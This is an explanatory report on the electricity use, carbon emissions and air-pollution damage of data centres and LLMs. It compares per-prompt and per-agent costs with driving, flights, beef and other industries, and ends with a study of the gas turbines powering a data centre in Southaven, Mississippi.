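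Companies won't build most of the data centres in these queues. A place in a queue costs far less than a data centre, and a developer who hasn't chosen a site can apply for several. Companies that do build often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first, because they fill the halls with servers over several years. Even a full site draws less than its capacity, as the Harvard team's 58% figure suggests.

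The IEA takes supply limits into account. Manufacturers are short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the agency expects that shortage to last at least through 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and transformers and grid connections are also scarce. Financing could run short too. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were on course to spend 75% more in 2026. That is more than they can pay from their own funds, so construction now depends on the willingness of lenders and shareholders to finance it.

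This approach has worked fairly well so far, since growth in 2025 matched the IEA's earlier projection. It is better at ruling out very fast growth before 2030 than at predicting what follows, because manufacturers respond to shortages by building factories. The IEA says electricity use could exceed its projection after 2030 as bottlenecks ease and energy-intensive uses spread.

Emissions forecasts have the same weakness. One forecast, of 101.5 million tonnes a year for 60 planned American data centres, holds only if companies finish all 60. It is about four times what the Harvard team found for 403 working data centres. It is probably also the source of a widely shared headline that planned American data centres will emit as much CO2 as 24 million cars.

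The Next Web's *How many cars’ worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* instead traces the headline to a Cornell University study, which projects that American AI servers will emit 24 to 44 million tonnes a year by 2030, equivalent to 5 to 10 million cars. It suggests that somebody mistook 24 million tonnes for 24 million cars. But a car emits between four and five tonnes a year, so 24 million cars emit roughly 100 million tonnes, which is very close to the figure for the 60 planned centres. If the number came from there, the arithmetic was correct, and the mistakes were attributing it to Cornell and treating every planned centre as certain to be built.

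### Gas plants on site

Some developers don't want to wait years for a grid connection, so they plan to generate their own power, mostly from natural gas. Planned and operating projects in the United States total about 90 GW of on-site generation, but only about 2 GW is running, according to Techstrong. Satellite images show that around a fifth of the on-site gas projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site generation to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

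Most data centre developers still prefer the grid to generating their own power on site. The load at an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its capacity within a second, and a site without a grid connection has no outside backup if a turbine fails. The IEA calculates that developers therefore need to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand. Turbines are also in short supply, so on-site power may not be faster than a grid connection.

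Emissions could still be large. If 15 to 27 GW of gas plants ran at two thirds of their capacity, they would generate about 90 to 160 TWh a year. An efficient gas plant emits around 450 grams per kilowatt-hour and a small or simple one around 640, so emissions would be 40 to 100 million tonnes a year. The IEA projects about 350 million tonnes for all data centres in 2035.

A single project can add significantly to the sector's emissions. Developers have a permit for 7.65 GW of gas capacity at GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, but have not yet built it. Running at two thirds of capacity, it would emit 20 to 29 million tonnes a year, about as much as generating the electricity for all 403 sites in the Harvard study. Amazon also plans a Texas campus that would generate its own power from gas, and The Next Web reports that it could become one of the country's biggest single polluters.

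### What the largest companies report

Hyperscale operators, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, control about 44% of the world's data centre capacity, up from 20% in 2017. That share could reach 61% by 2030, according to *Built at any cost*, an article in the technology trade publication Computing.

According to a count by the advocacy group Climate Action Against Disinformation, cited by Borenstein and McDermott, the biggest technology companies' electricity use rose 240% between 2022 and 2025, to 3.4 times its 2022 level. Their location-based emissions would have stayed flat only if the carbon intensity of their grids had fallen by about 70% in those three years, which no large grid has managed. If the count is even roughly right, their emissions from electricity must have risen.

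Their reports can still show falling emissions, because a company that buys enough clean power under contract can use several times as much electricity while its market-based total shrinks. *Data center power has quadrupled*, by Clarity AI, a firm that supplies sustainability data to investors, warns that low market-based totals can hide a climate risk that shareholders are not pricing in.

Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate renewable power agreements in 2025, according to the IEA, and some of the wind and solar farms they cover would not exist without them. Data centre operators' agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors are much further from producing electricity. These grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW, but they are conditional, and nobody has yet shown that such reactors work at scale.

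*Climate Divide Data Centers*, by the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, matched about 6,700 data centres with the electricity mix of their regions instead of using company reports. It found that Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, was also the largest emitter. The foreword's accusation that Amazon puts "unscrupulous profit interests" above the public good goes well beyond this calculation. As the market leader, Amazon would probably have the highest total emissions even if its electricity were no dirtier than its rivals'.

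### Why small requests add up to a large sector

The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would use less than 4 TWh a year. At 0.3 Wh per reply, 4 TWh a year is enough for 36 billion replies a day. Simple chatbot questions therefore can't account for the sector's electricity use, or for much of its growth.

If a billion people use LLMs (a round-number assumption), the 110 to 210 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 comes to 110 to 210 kWh per user, or about 40 to 80 kg of CO2 at 375 grams per kilowatt-hour. All data centres together used 485 kWh per LLM user. Sending 20 typical prompts a day uses 2.2 kWh a year, so the per-user figure for AI-focused data centres is 50 to 95 times higher.

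Heavier uses and training account for part of that gap. The table gives estimates of the electricity used by chatbots and coding agents, based on per-use figures from Epoch AI, Oviedo and colleagues, Couch, and Hausfather, and on assumed numbers of users.

| Use | Assumption | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, short replies only | 1 billion people, 20 prompts a day, 0.3 Wh each | 2.2 |
| Chat, with some longer queries | Same prompts, average of 0.7 Wh | 5.1 |
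| Chat, one query in ten a long reasoning task | Same prompts, average of 1.7 Wh | 12 |
| Coding agents, at Couch's rate | 10 million people, 240 days a year | 3.2 |
| Coding agents, at Hausfather's rate | 10 million people, every day | 11 |

The lowest figures for chat and agents add up to about 5 TWh, and the highest to about 23 TWh. If training takes 40% of AI energy, as Masley estimates for the United States, including it raises the totals to about 9 and 39 TWh, which is 4% to 35% of the electricity used at AI-focused data centres.

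The true share for LLMs is probably higher, because the table leaves out a lot of their work. Companies run LLMs inside their own software to sort documents and answer customers, and search engines use them to write summaries that users did not request. The remaining electricity goes to image and video generation, to the systems that choose advertisements and recommend videos, and to idle chips. No developer or agency publishes the split. On this evidence, LLMs used at least about 9 TWh in 2025, if the numbers of users are about right, and at most about 210 TWh, which is 43% of all data centre use. At 375 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, that is 3 to 79 million tonnes.

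Both ways of counting are useful. The 2.2 kWh figure is close to what the data centre would save if one chatbot user stopped. The 110 to 210 kWh figure divides the electricity for the whole AI build-out among its users, so the share of a person who asks for a recipe includes some of the electricity for other people's coding agents and next year's training runs.

Total electricity use can rise even as each AI task becomes more efficient. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet consumption at AI-focused sites rose by half in 2025. At those rates, the sites did roughly 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of equal difficulty. The number of active users at the major providers only tripled over the past year, so most of the increase came from more computing per user and from training. If everyone in the table's first row sent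 twice as many short prompts, the extra 2.2 TWh would equal about 3% of the sector's growth in 2025.

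## How do these costs compare with other sources of emissions?

A year of ordinary chatbot use emits about as much CO2 as driving two and a half miles. A year of heavy work with coding agents emits as much as driving 560 to 1,280 miles, which is less than one return flight across the Atlantic. The world's data centres cause about half a percent of global CO2 emissions, roughly a thirtieth of what road vehicles emit. But data centres accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, so their impact looks much larger when judged by growth than by totals.

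### One person's year

The table compares LLM use with other things a person might do in a year. Its figures use 370 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of electricity and exclude emissions from manufacturing cars, aircraft, screens and chips. Where an activity also releases methane or other greenhouse gases, the figure is in CO2-equivalent (CO2e), the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming over a century.

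| Activity | Assumption | kg a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 20 typical prompts a day | 0.8 |
| Chatbot, with a share of training | Same prompts | 1.4 |
| Video streaming | 2 hours a day | 20–65 |
| Coding agents, at Couch's rate | Every day | 180 |
| Coding agents, at Hausfather's rate | Every day | 410 |
| Clothing, shoes and household textiles | Average EU resident | 355 (CO2e) |
| One return flight, London to New York | Economy seat | 830 |
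| Beef | 26 kg, about the American average | 860–2,600 (CO2e) |
| Gas heating and hot water | 11,500 kWh of gas, one household | 2,100 |
| Driving | 10,000 miles in a sedan | 3,200 |

The driving figure uses Masley's 320 grams per mile. A modern airliner burns about 3 litres of fuel per passenger for every 100 km, and burning each litre emits about 2.5 kg of CO2, so a round-trip flight of 11,000 km emits roughly 830 kg per passenger. Contrails and nitrogen oxides also cause warming, perhaps as much as the CO2 does. A business-class seat takes up two or three times the space of an economy seat, so its share of the emissions is larger.

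Beef has the widest range because farms differ so much. Poore and Nemecek (2018, *Science*) combined data from about 38,700 farms and found an average of around 100 kg of CO2e per kilogram of meat from beef herds and 33 kg from dairy herds. The higher average includes cattle raised on recently cleared forest, and American beef is probably closer to the lower average. The textile figure is the European Environment Agency's estimate for 2022.

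On these numbers, one transatlantic return flight emits as much as a thousand years of 20 prompts a day, or between two and five years of heavy agent use. Masley estimates that an American would have to send 2,000 prompts a day to raise their emissions by 1%, and adds that anyone who did so would have little time left for driving. The argument about time is weaker than the arithmetic, because people send prompts at work or on the train, and an evening spent with a chatbot might replace a low-emission activity such as reading a novel.

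Streaming is a closer comparison, since it also runs on data centres. Willison (2025) compared Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per prompt with an IEA analyst's estimate that an hour of Netflix used 120 to 240 Wh in 2019, and found that one prompt uses as much electricity as 5 to 10 seconds of video. The IEA later cut its streaming estimate to about 80 Wh, which raises the equivalent to about 15 seconds. The streaming figure includes the television and the home's internet equipment, but the prompt figure covers only the data centre. A laptop uses about 0.5 Wh per minute, so reading a reply for a minute uses more electricity than generating it. Adding that minute of laptop use to every prompt raises the chatbot user's total from 0.8 kg to about 2.2 kg, still far below the streaming total.

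### Infrastructure on both sides

Critics often object that such comparisons leave out the enormous building programme that makes a prompt's low emissions possible. Masley replies that driving and television also depend on infrastructure, and that these emissions would roughly cancel out if analysts counted them on both sides. American road maintenance, for instance, emits 69 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

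Indirect emissions should be counted for both cars and chatbots, but they add proportionally much more to chatbots. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so road maintenance adds about 21 grams of emissions to each mile, or 7%. Manufacturing the car adds perhaps another 15%. For a chatbot, training adds about 67%. Dividing the emissions from the electricity used by all AI-focused data centres among a billion LLM users gives 40 to 80 kg per user a year, at least 50 times the direct figure. AI companies are building far more capacity than ordinary chat use requires, while highway agencies are not building far ahead of traffic.

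Even so, 40 to 80 kg is equivalent to driving 125 to 250 miles, so an ordinary user's share is small under either method. Heavy agent users' emissions are much closer to those of other activities. Adding training at Masley's rate raises Hausfather's figure from 410 kg to nearly 700 kg, close to that of the flight.

The table compares individuals' shares of total emissions. If one passenger stays home, the plane still flies with an empty seat, just as the servers keep running when one person stops using a chatbot. In both cases emissions fall later, if airlines schedule fewer flights or operators buy fewer chips.

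### Data centres beside other industries

Energy-related CO2 emissions reached nearly 38.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Electricity for data centres caused 180 to 220 million tonnes, or 0.5% to 0.6% of that total. Including hardware and buildings raises the share to about 0.7%. LLMs account for 0.01% to 0.2%.

| Sector | Billion tonnes a year | What the figure covers |
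|---|---|---|
| Road transport | 6 | CO2 from fuel |
| Cattle | 3.8 | CO2e, including methane, feed and cleared land |
| Steel | 2.8 | CO2 from the plants, without purchased electricity |
| Cement | 2.4 | CO2 from kilns and from the limestone itself |
| Fashion | 0.9–2.1 | CO2e, from fibre to shop |
| Aviation | 1 | CO2 from fuel, without contrails |
| Air conditioning | 1 | CO2 from electricity, without leaking refrigerants |
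| All data centres | 0.18–0.22 | CO2 from electricity |
| Bitcoin | 0.04 | CO2e from electricity |
| LLMs | 0.003–0.08 | CO2 from electricity |

The figures for road transport, steel, cement, aviation and air conditioning are rounded IEA estimates for recent years. The cattle figure comes from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which published it in 2023 using 2015 data. The fashion industry has no official total. The consultancy McKinsey estimated its emissions at 2.1 billion tonnes for 2018, and the Apparel Impact Institute, an industry body, has since estimated less than half that.

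These rows overlap, so they can't be added up. For example, clothing factories burn coal and buy electricity, and lorries deliver cement. The rows also don't all count the same sources of emissions. The steel figure leaves out purchased electricity, which would add about a billion tonnes, while data centres' emissions come almost entirely from electricity. Including steelmakers' electricity would bring steel level with cattle, but data centres would still emit far less than any of the seven sectors above them. A 3.3% cut in road transport emissions would save as much CO2 as closing every data centre in the world.

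Air conditioning is the cleanest comparison because it also runs on grid electricity around the world. It uses about 2,100 TWh a year, more than four times as much as data centres. Cryptocurrency is the sector nearest in size to LLMs. In 2025 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that Bitcoin mining uses 138 TWh a year and emits about 40 million tonnes. LLMs use between 9 and 210 TWh, so they could use more or less than Bitcoin mining.

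Data centres produce 0.3% to 0.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions on either of two estimates of the 2025 total. Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) reports a total of 54.1 billion tonnes of CO2e from the EU's emissions database, while the monitoring coalition Climate TRACE (2026) gives 60.6 billion. By 2030, data centres could produce 1% of CO2 emissions in the IEA's central scenario, or 1.4% if they grow faster, according to Gabbatiss.

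### Growth in electricity demand

Global electricity use grew by around 800 TWh in 2025, and data centres accounted for 70 TWh of that, or 9%, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Electric vehicles added about as much, 66 TWh, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey by the energy research group Ember. The survey's figure for data centres is lower, at 60 TWh, but it comes from an earlier IEA projection.

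In the United States, electricity demand rose by about 2%, or roughly 90 TWh, and data centres contributed around half of that growth. Their increase of about 45 TWh was nearly two thirds of the growth in data centre demand worldwide. Outside the United States, data centres made up only 3% to 4% of the increase in electricity demand.

The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that world electricity consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. It expects the United States to contribute 420 TWh of this increase, with data centres accounting for about half of the US growth.

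| Where and when | Growth in all electricity use, TWh | Data centres' part, TWh | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| Rest of the world, 2025 | 710 | 25 | 4% |
| United States, 2025–2030 | 420 | 210 | 50% |
| Rest of the world, 2025–2030 | 4,980 | 255 | 5% |

Data centres' share of growth in American electricity demand in 2025 is less certain than the IEA's wording suggests. Fulghum and colleagues found that demand grew by 131 TWh, or 3%. If that total is right and data centres added 45 TWh, their share was about a third. The IEA expects data centres to account for more than half of demand growth in Japan to 2030, a larger share than in the United States. According to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*, they could account for a fifth in Malaysia.

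Industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning are each projected to add more to global electricity demand than data centres. Gabbatiss reports IEA projections from 2025 in which industry adds 1,936 TWh between 2024 and 2030, electric vehicles 838 TWh, air conditioning 651 TWh and data centres 530 TWh. China alone is projected to add about 2,600 TWh between 2025 and 2030, roughly what the European Union uses now.

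*IEA* (Evans, 2026), Carbon Brief's summary of the International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*, reports that cooling will drive 40% of the rise in "useful energy" over the next decade. Useful energy measures the service people receive, such as cold air or motion. An air conditioner removes about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so cooling's share of electricity growth is much lower than 40%.

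The same increase in electricity use can also raise or lower emissions, depending on what the electricity is used for. Electric cars add to demand, but each one replaces a car that burns petrol, and the IEA estimates that those sold since 2019 avoided about 100 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025. Data centres bring no comparable automatic saving, and any emissions AI avoids elsewhere depend on how people use it.

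### Why the two tests disagree

American data centres account for such a large share of growth in electricity demand partly because other American demand had hardly risen for 15 years. Suppose a country uses 1,000 TWh of electricity a year and a new industry grows from nothing to 10 TWh. The industry accounts for half of the growth if everyone else's use also rises by 10 TWh, but only a tenth if everyone else's use rises by 90 TWh. Its share of total use is about 1% in both cases.

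The same effect appears in global electricity demand from one year to the next. According to Fulghum and colleagues, demand grew by 1,265 TWh in 2024, a year of severe heatwaves, and by 849 TWh in 2025, which was milder. The same 70 TWh increase from data centres would have been 6% of growth in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

A source's share of the growth in emissions can be almost meaningless. Energy-related CO2 emissions rose by 145 million tonnes in 2025. At 375 grams per kilowatt-hour, generating the extra electricity for data centres emitted about 26 million tonnes, or 18% of the rise. But American power companies added more than 75 million tonnes by switching from gas to coal after gas prices rose, and the IEA attributes about 90 million tonnes to the weather. These causes add up to more than the total rise because emissions fell elsewhere, notably in China. In the power sector alone, Fulghum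 and colleagues found that emissions fell by 6 million tonnes, so data centres' share of the growth there has no sensible value. Evans reports that global CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025. If so, there will be no growth in the following years from which to calculate a share.

Growth also matters because power companies build new plants and lines when they expect demand to rise, which helps explain why Virginia and Texas are planning gas plants. In 2025, the increase in clean generation slightly exceeded the increase in world electricity demand, and fossil generation fell by 38 TWh. If data centres had not grown and developers had still built the same wind and solar farms, fossil generation could have fallen by up to 108 TWh.

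An activity's share of total emissions is the better guide to how much warming it causes now, but it doesn't show how that will change. At 15% growth a year, data centres' electricity use would double every five years, and their share of world electricity would rise from 1.5% in 2025 to about 3% in 2030 and well above 5% by 2040. The IEA expects annual growth to slow from around 90 TWh before 2030 to less than 50 TWh afterwards, and puts data centres below 1.5% of energy-sector emissions until 2035. The claim that the sector's emissions are trivial depends on that forecast. The agency also expects data centres to be among the few sectors whose emissions keep rising, along with road transport and aviation.

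The largest sources of emissions are also still growing. Transport was the largest source of emissions growth in the first half of 2026, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Transportation Sector Largest Source of Emissions Growth in 2026*.

### Emissions by income

Lucas Chancel estimated in *Nature Sustainability* (2022) that the 10% of people with the highest emissions caused 48% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, and the 50% with the lowest caused 12%. These groups correspond closely to the rich and the poor. The world average was about 6 tonnes of CO2e per person, so the average was around 29 tonnes in the top 10% and about 1.4 tonnes in the bottom 50%.

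Sending an LLM twenty prompts a day adds only 0.003% to the footprint of a typical person in the top tenth and 0.06% to that of a typical person in the bottom half. Heavy agent use would add 0.6% to 1.4% for someone in the top tenth and 13% to 29% for someone in the bottom half, though almost nobody in the bottom half could afford the $15 to $20 a day it costs. Even if the top tenth caused all 79 million tonnes in the highest estimate of LLM emissions, their total emissions would rise by about 0.3%.

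Chancel counts emissions from investment as well as consumption, and finds that most of the emissions of the richest 1% come from their investments. The *World Inequality Report 2026* assigns companies' emissions to their owners. By that method, the richest 10% account for 77% of the emissions linked to private capital, and the poorest half for 3%.

Consumption accounting assigns a data centre's emissions to the people who use its services, while ownership accounting assigns them to shareholders. If a technology company worth $4 trillion emitted 20 million tonnes a year, someone who owned $1 million of its shares would be responsible for 5 tonnes under ownership accounting. That is about 12 times as much as a programmer working at Hausfather's rate, even if the shareholder had never used a chatbot.

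The climate inequality associated with LLMs is mostly about who owns the infrastructure being built. Unequal ownership of polluting industries is older than LLMs, which are a small part of it. The same investors own shares in oil companies, airlines and steelmakers, which emit far more per dollar invested.

### Whether a small share excuses anything

A half-percent share of emissions is not much of a reason by itself to dismiss a source. Britain emits around 1% of the world's CO2, and hardly anyone concludes that British emissions don't matter. Any activity can be divided into parts small enough to dismiss, and dismissing every part would mean dismissing the whole activity. Aviation produces about 2.6% of energy-related CO2, flights to holiday resorts produce part of that, and one airline's flights to one resort produce too little to appear in any statistic.

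In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases a thousand victims' pain by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, and Parfit thought that no torturer could excuse himself by saying that his own press made no perceptible difference. Similarly, a tonne of CO2 harms no identifiable person but adds to a total that harms many.

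Those who think LLMs matter little can accept all of this and still argue that people should use their limited money, attention and political goodwill where they cut emissions most. A campaign that persuaded a million people to give up their 20 prompts a day would save at most 1,400 tonnes of emissions a year, including those from training. Persuading 1,700 people to skip one transatlantic return flight each would save the same amount and would probably be easier.

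If each tonne of emissions does $200 of damage, a chatbot user does about 16 cents of harm a year, a heavy agent user $36 to $82, a transatlantic passenger $166 and a driver $640. Parfit's argument shows that the 16 cents of harm is real and that the user has some reason to care about it, but not that the user should think about it before the harm from driving.

The argument from priorities is also weak because the largest source of emissions isn't always the easiest to cut. Priorities should depend on how many tonnes an extra dollar or hour of campaigning removes. Cutting emissions from cars involves about a billion owners, and a cattle herd may be a family's only wealth. Hyperscale operators, by contrast, control 44% of data centre capacity, have plenty of money, and are now choosing power supplies for buildings that will run for decades. Halving the emissions from data centres' electricity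 would save 90 to 110 million tonnes a year, as much as cutting road transport emissions by nearly 2%, and might take the cooperation of a few dozen companies. Individuals should therefore probably ignore chatbot use when deciding what to give up, but officials have good reason to look at data centres early when deciding which industries to regulate.

The argument also assumes that attention is limited in this way, which may not be true. Someone who stops using a chatbot may feel they have done their part and fly anyway, or may become more careful about everything. Comparing tonnes of emissions doesn't show which response is more common.

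### Emissions for each unit of benefit

Total emissions also don't account for how much people benefit from the activities that produce them. Road transport emits 30 times as much as data centres, but it also takes food to shops and most people to work. Masley considers both total emissions and the value people get from them, though value is harder to measure.

Comparing emissions by benefit works best when two activities do the same job. Beef and peas both supply protein, and Poore and Nemecek found that 100 grams of protein from a beef herd causes about 50 kg of CO2e, against 0.4 kg for peas. This comparison is far more useful to a cook than the beef industry's total emissions. Similarly, an LLM agent that fixes a software bug can be compared with another way of fixing it, including the electricity the programmer's computer uses over the extra hours. A chatbot reply can be compared with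 an ordinary search in the same way if both answer the question.

Money is the only common measure for comparing activities that do different jobs, though it is a rough one. Couch's median day with coding agents emitted about 0.5 kg of CO2 and cost $15 to $20, or around 25 to 30 grams per dollar. Including training raises this to 40 to 55 grams. The world economy emits roughly 330 grams per dollar of output, and petrol at $4 a gallon emits more than 2 kg per dollar. By this measure, agents are a low-carbon way to spend money, though subscribers who pay a flat fee get more computing, and so cause more emissions, per dollar.

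Measuring benefits in dollars overstates those that go to rich people, since a programmer's employer can pay $20 for a convenience while a poor family may be unable to pay $20 for heat. It also leaves out the value of free services, which include most chatbot use. Some LLM output causes emissions with almost no benefit, such as a search engine's summary that the user didn't request and scrolls past.

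Emissions per dollar can stay low while total emissions, which drive warming, keep growing. If spending on agents rose a hundredfold and emissions per dollar stayed the same, emissions from agents would also rise a hundredfold. Benefit per tonne is the right basis for deciding which uses to keep and for choosing between two ways of doing a task. But staying within a carbon limit depends on total emissions, and for agents that total depends mainly on how fast their use grows and what kind of power plants supply them.

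## What harm do data centres do through air pollution and water use?

Power plants that supplied American data centres did about $25 billion of damage in 2025, four fifths of it through climate change and the rest through deaths from air pollution. The damage was about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a short chatbot reply does about 0.003 cents of damage, and a year of heavy work with coding agents does about $47. Data centres use a small share of the country's water, but some take a lot from towns where it is scarce.

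### From electricity to dollars

The $25 billion comes from *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Carnegie Mellon University. The calculation has four steps.

1. A commercial database gives the computing power in use and the PUE of about 2,800 working data centres. Muller multiplies these by the 8,760 hours in a year and by an assumed load of 55%. The total is 251 TWh, between 5% and 6% of American electricity.
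2. Each site gets the average emissions of its regional grid, with clean plants included in the average. The pollutants include CO2, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles.
3. A model called AP4 estimates how much fine-particle pollution these emissions add in every county, often hundreds of miles from the power plant. It combines that with each county's population, ages and death rates to estimate the extra deaths.
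4. Muller values each death at about $10 million and each tonne of CO2 at about $190, and adds up the results.

Economists infer the $10 million from surveys and from the extra pay that people accept for slightly riskier work, so it reflects the value people place on small risks of death, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 workers each want $100 more to take a job that will kill one of them, the extra pay they want adds up to $10 million for one death.

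Greenhouse gases account for $20.0 billion of the total and air pollution for $4.6 billion, equivalent to roughly 460 deaths a year at $10 million per death. Less than a fifth of the total is health damage, although Bove (2026), in the Fortune article *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health*, presents the whole sum as health costs for people living near data centres. The health damage is also spread widely, because particles drift a long way and the power plants may be far from the data centres they supply. The counties with the most health damage are in large cities, where more people breathe the particles.

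The electricity total includes 121 cryptocurrency mines, which use 51 TWh and cause $5.2 billion of the damage. Without them, Muller's data centres use about 200 TWh, which is probably too low. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates 192 TWh for 2024, also without cryptocurrency, and a 22% rise in 2025, which makes about 234 TWh. At Muller's rate of damage per TWh, that would cause $23 billion of harm. The headline figure is therefore about right for ordinary data centres, partly because including the mines offsets the low estimate for the rest.

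The estimate of climate damage may be somewhat high. At $190 a tonne, $20 billion of damage implies 420 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, compared with a national average of 370 and the 314 that Guidi and colleagues found for hyperscale sites. Inflation could explain some of this gap, because the $190 is in 2020 dollars and Muller reports results in 2025 dollars.

### The price of a tonne

Muller's range of $10 billion to $33 billion comes from changing one assumption at a time. The last two columns of the table show each total per kWh of electricity used and the resulting amount for a heavy agent user, who uses 480 kWh a year.

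| Assumption | Climate, $bn | Air pollution, $bn | Total, $bn | Cents per kWh | Heavy agent user, $ a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 20.0 | 4.6 | 24.6 | 9.8 | 47 |
| CO2 at $50 a tonne | 5.3 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 19 |
| Fine particles more deadly | 20.0 | 10.7 | 30.7 | 12.2 | 59 |
| Sites run at 75% load | 27.3 | 6.3 | 33.6 | 9.8 | 47 |

The damage estimate depends most on the social cost of carbon. The Biden administration set the $50 value in 2021 and the $190 value in 2023. The newer value uses updated climate and damage models and gives more weight to future harm. If people discount later harm by 3% a year, $100 of flood damage a century from now counts as about $5 today. At 2%, it counts as about $14. The choice of rate is partly ethical, and measurements of data centres can't settle it. Even with the lower social cost of carbon, the damage is $9.9 billion a year, and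 more than half of it is still climate damage.

The estimated damage per kilowatt-hour also depends on how deadly fine particles are assumed to be. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) projects that the public health cost of American data centres could exceed $20 billion in 2028, with households in the worst-hit counties bearing about seven times the average. This is compatible with Muller's much lower figure of $4.6 billion. Muller's estimate for 2025 rises to $10.7 billion if particles are assumed to be more deadly, and Berkeley Lab's central forecast of data centre electricity use in 2028, 464 TWh, is nearly twice Muller's total. Scaling the $10.7 billion to that forecast gives about $20 billion.

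The damage equals about 5% of the $544 billion that the data processing and hosting industry adds to GDP. In North Dakota, the annual damage is more than five times the industry's GDP ($665 million against $121 million), and in Wyoming it is about twice ($244 million against $114 million). These state ratios don't measure harm to local residents, because most of the damage is climate damage, which falls on the whole world. Statisticians also record much of the industry's output far from the servers, so California has 37% of the industry's GDP but 2% of the damage. North Dakota still hosts a lot of polluting demand for very little local income.

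Muller expects planned sites to add another $21 billion a year in damage, though companies won't build all of them. emLab's *Mapping the environmental costs of U.S. data centers*, a project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, uses marginal emission rates. It attributes about 97% of the projected rise in damage between 2024 and 2030 to greater electricity use and the remaining 3% to changes in where companies build.

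### Damage per prompt

At 9.8 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour, a 0.3 Wh reply does about $0.00003 of damage, or a dollar's worth every 34,000 replies. Someone who sends 20 queries a day does about 22 cents of damage a year. This is more than the 16 cents from carbon alone at $200 a tonne because it includes air pollution and assumes slightly dirtier electricity. A long reasoning query, which Oviedo and colleagues estimate uses 3.91 Wh, does about $0.0004 of damage.

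Agents are again the exception. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of 132 published energy estimates, puts one task delegated to a coding agent at 440 times the energy of a short answer, or about 150 Wh, which does 1.5 cents of damage. Ten such tasks and 20 short answers use 1.5 kWh a day, which does $54 of damage a year. That is close to the $47 at Couch's rate, but it provides little independent support because the database draws on Couch's energy figures. Hausfather's 1,100 kWh a year does $108 of damage. Adding Masley's allowance for training raises the estimate at Couch's rate from $47 to about $78.

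These sums are large compared with the electricity bill but small compared with the price of the service. In six of the ten states with the most damage, the damage from a kilowatt-hour exceeds its average commercial price, so charging data centres for the damage would roughly double their power bills. But Couch's median day with agents did about 13 cents of damage and cost $15 to $20. Adding the damage to the price would raise it by less than 1%, so few programmers would change their habits.

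### Damage against productivity

Muller also provisionally compares the damage with AI's economic benefits. He assumes that AI accounts for 15% of data centres' electricity use, which makes its share of the damage $3.7 billion. If AI raises American GDP by 0.5%, or about $154 billion, the damage is 2.4% of the gain. If AI raises GDP by only 0.1%, the damage is 12% of the gain.

The 15% share was an IEA estimate and is probably out of date. AI-focused sites used between 110 and 210 TWh of the 485 TWh that data centres used worldwide in 2025, which is 23% to 43%. At those shares the damage would be $6 billion to $11 billion, or 4% to 7% of a 0.5% gain.

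The mismatch in dates is a bigger problem, because Muller compares the electricity AI used in 2025 with economic gains that forecasters expect by about 2030. Berkeley Lab's central forecast is that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, with AI servers using 55% of it, excluding their cooling. If electricity is no cleaner by then, powering those servers will cause about $35 billion of damage a year. That is 23% of a 0.5% gain in GDP and slightly more than a 0.1% gain. Muller's conclusion that the benefits outweigh the damage still holds if AI adds 0.5% or more to GDP, but by a much smaller margin than the 2.4% figure suggests.

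Nobody has yet measured the half percent. GDP also overstates the benefit, because it includes the cost of replacing worn-out chips. The people who gain are mostly not the people who breathe the particles or live with the warming.

### The turbines at Southaven

Muller's method treats every data centre as a customer of the grid, so it leaves out the power plants that developers build for themselves. The best-studied of these is in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis. Its gas turbines power the Colossus 2 data centre of SpaceXAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, and had about 1.8 GW of capacity by July 2026. State regulators classed the turbines as mobile equipment, which exempted them from the emission limits in a power plant's permit. Gas turbines produce nitrogen dioxide, a lung irritant, and the nearest official monitor for it that has been active recently is 25 km away.

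In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines. They subtracted the level 10 to 20 km away and compared the difference with the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. From April to July 2026, the difference was higher than in those years by about half the usual level over the site. This was the most unusual rise at any of 656 American urban locations in any year since 2020. The rise in August and September was more than twice as large.

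There is strong evidence that the turbines caused the rise in pollution. The pollution grew as more units arrived, spread in the direction of the 2026 winds, and built up when the wind was weak, as it does near a local source. Two other gas plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the rise.

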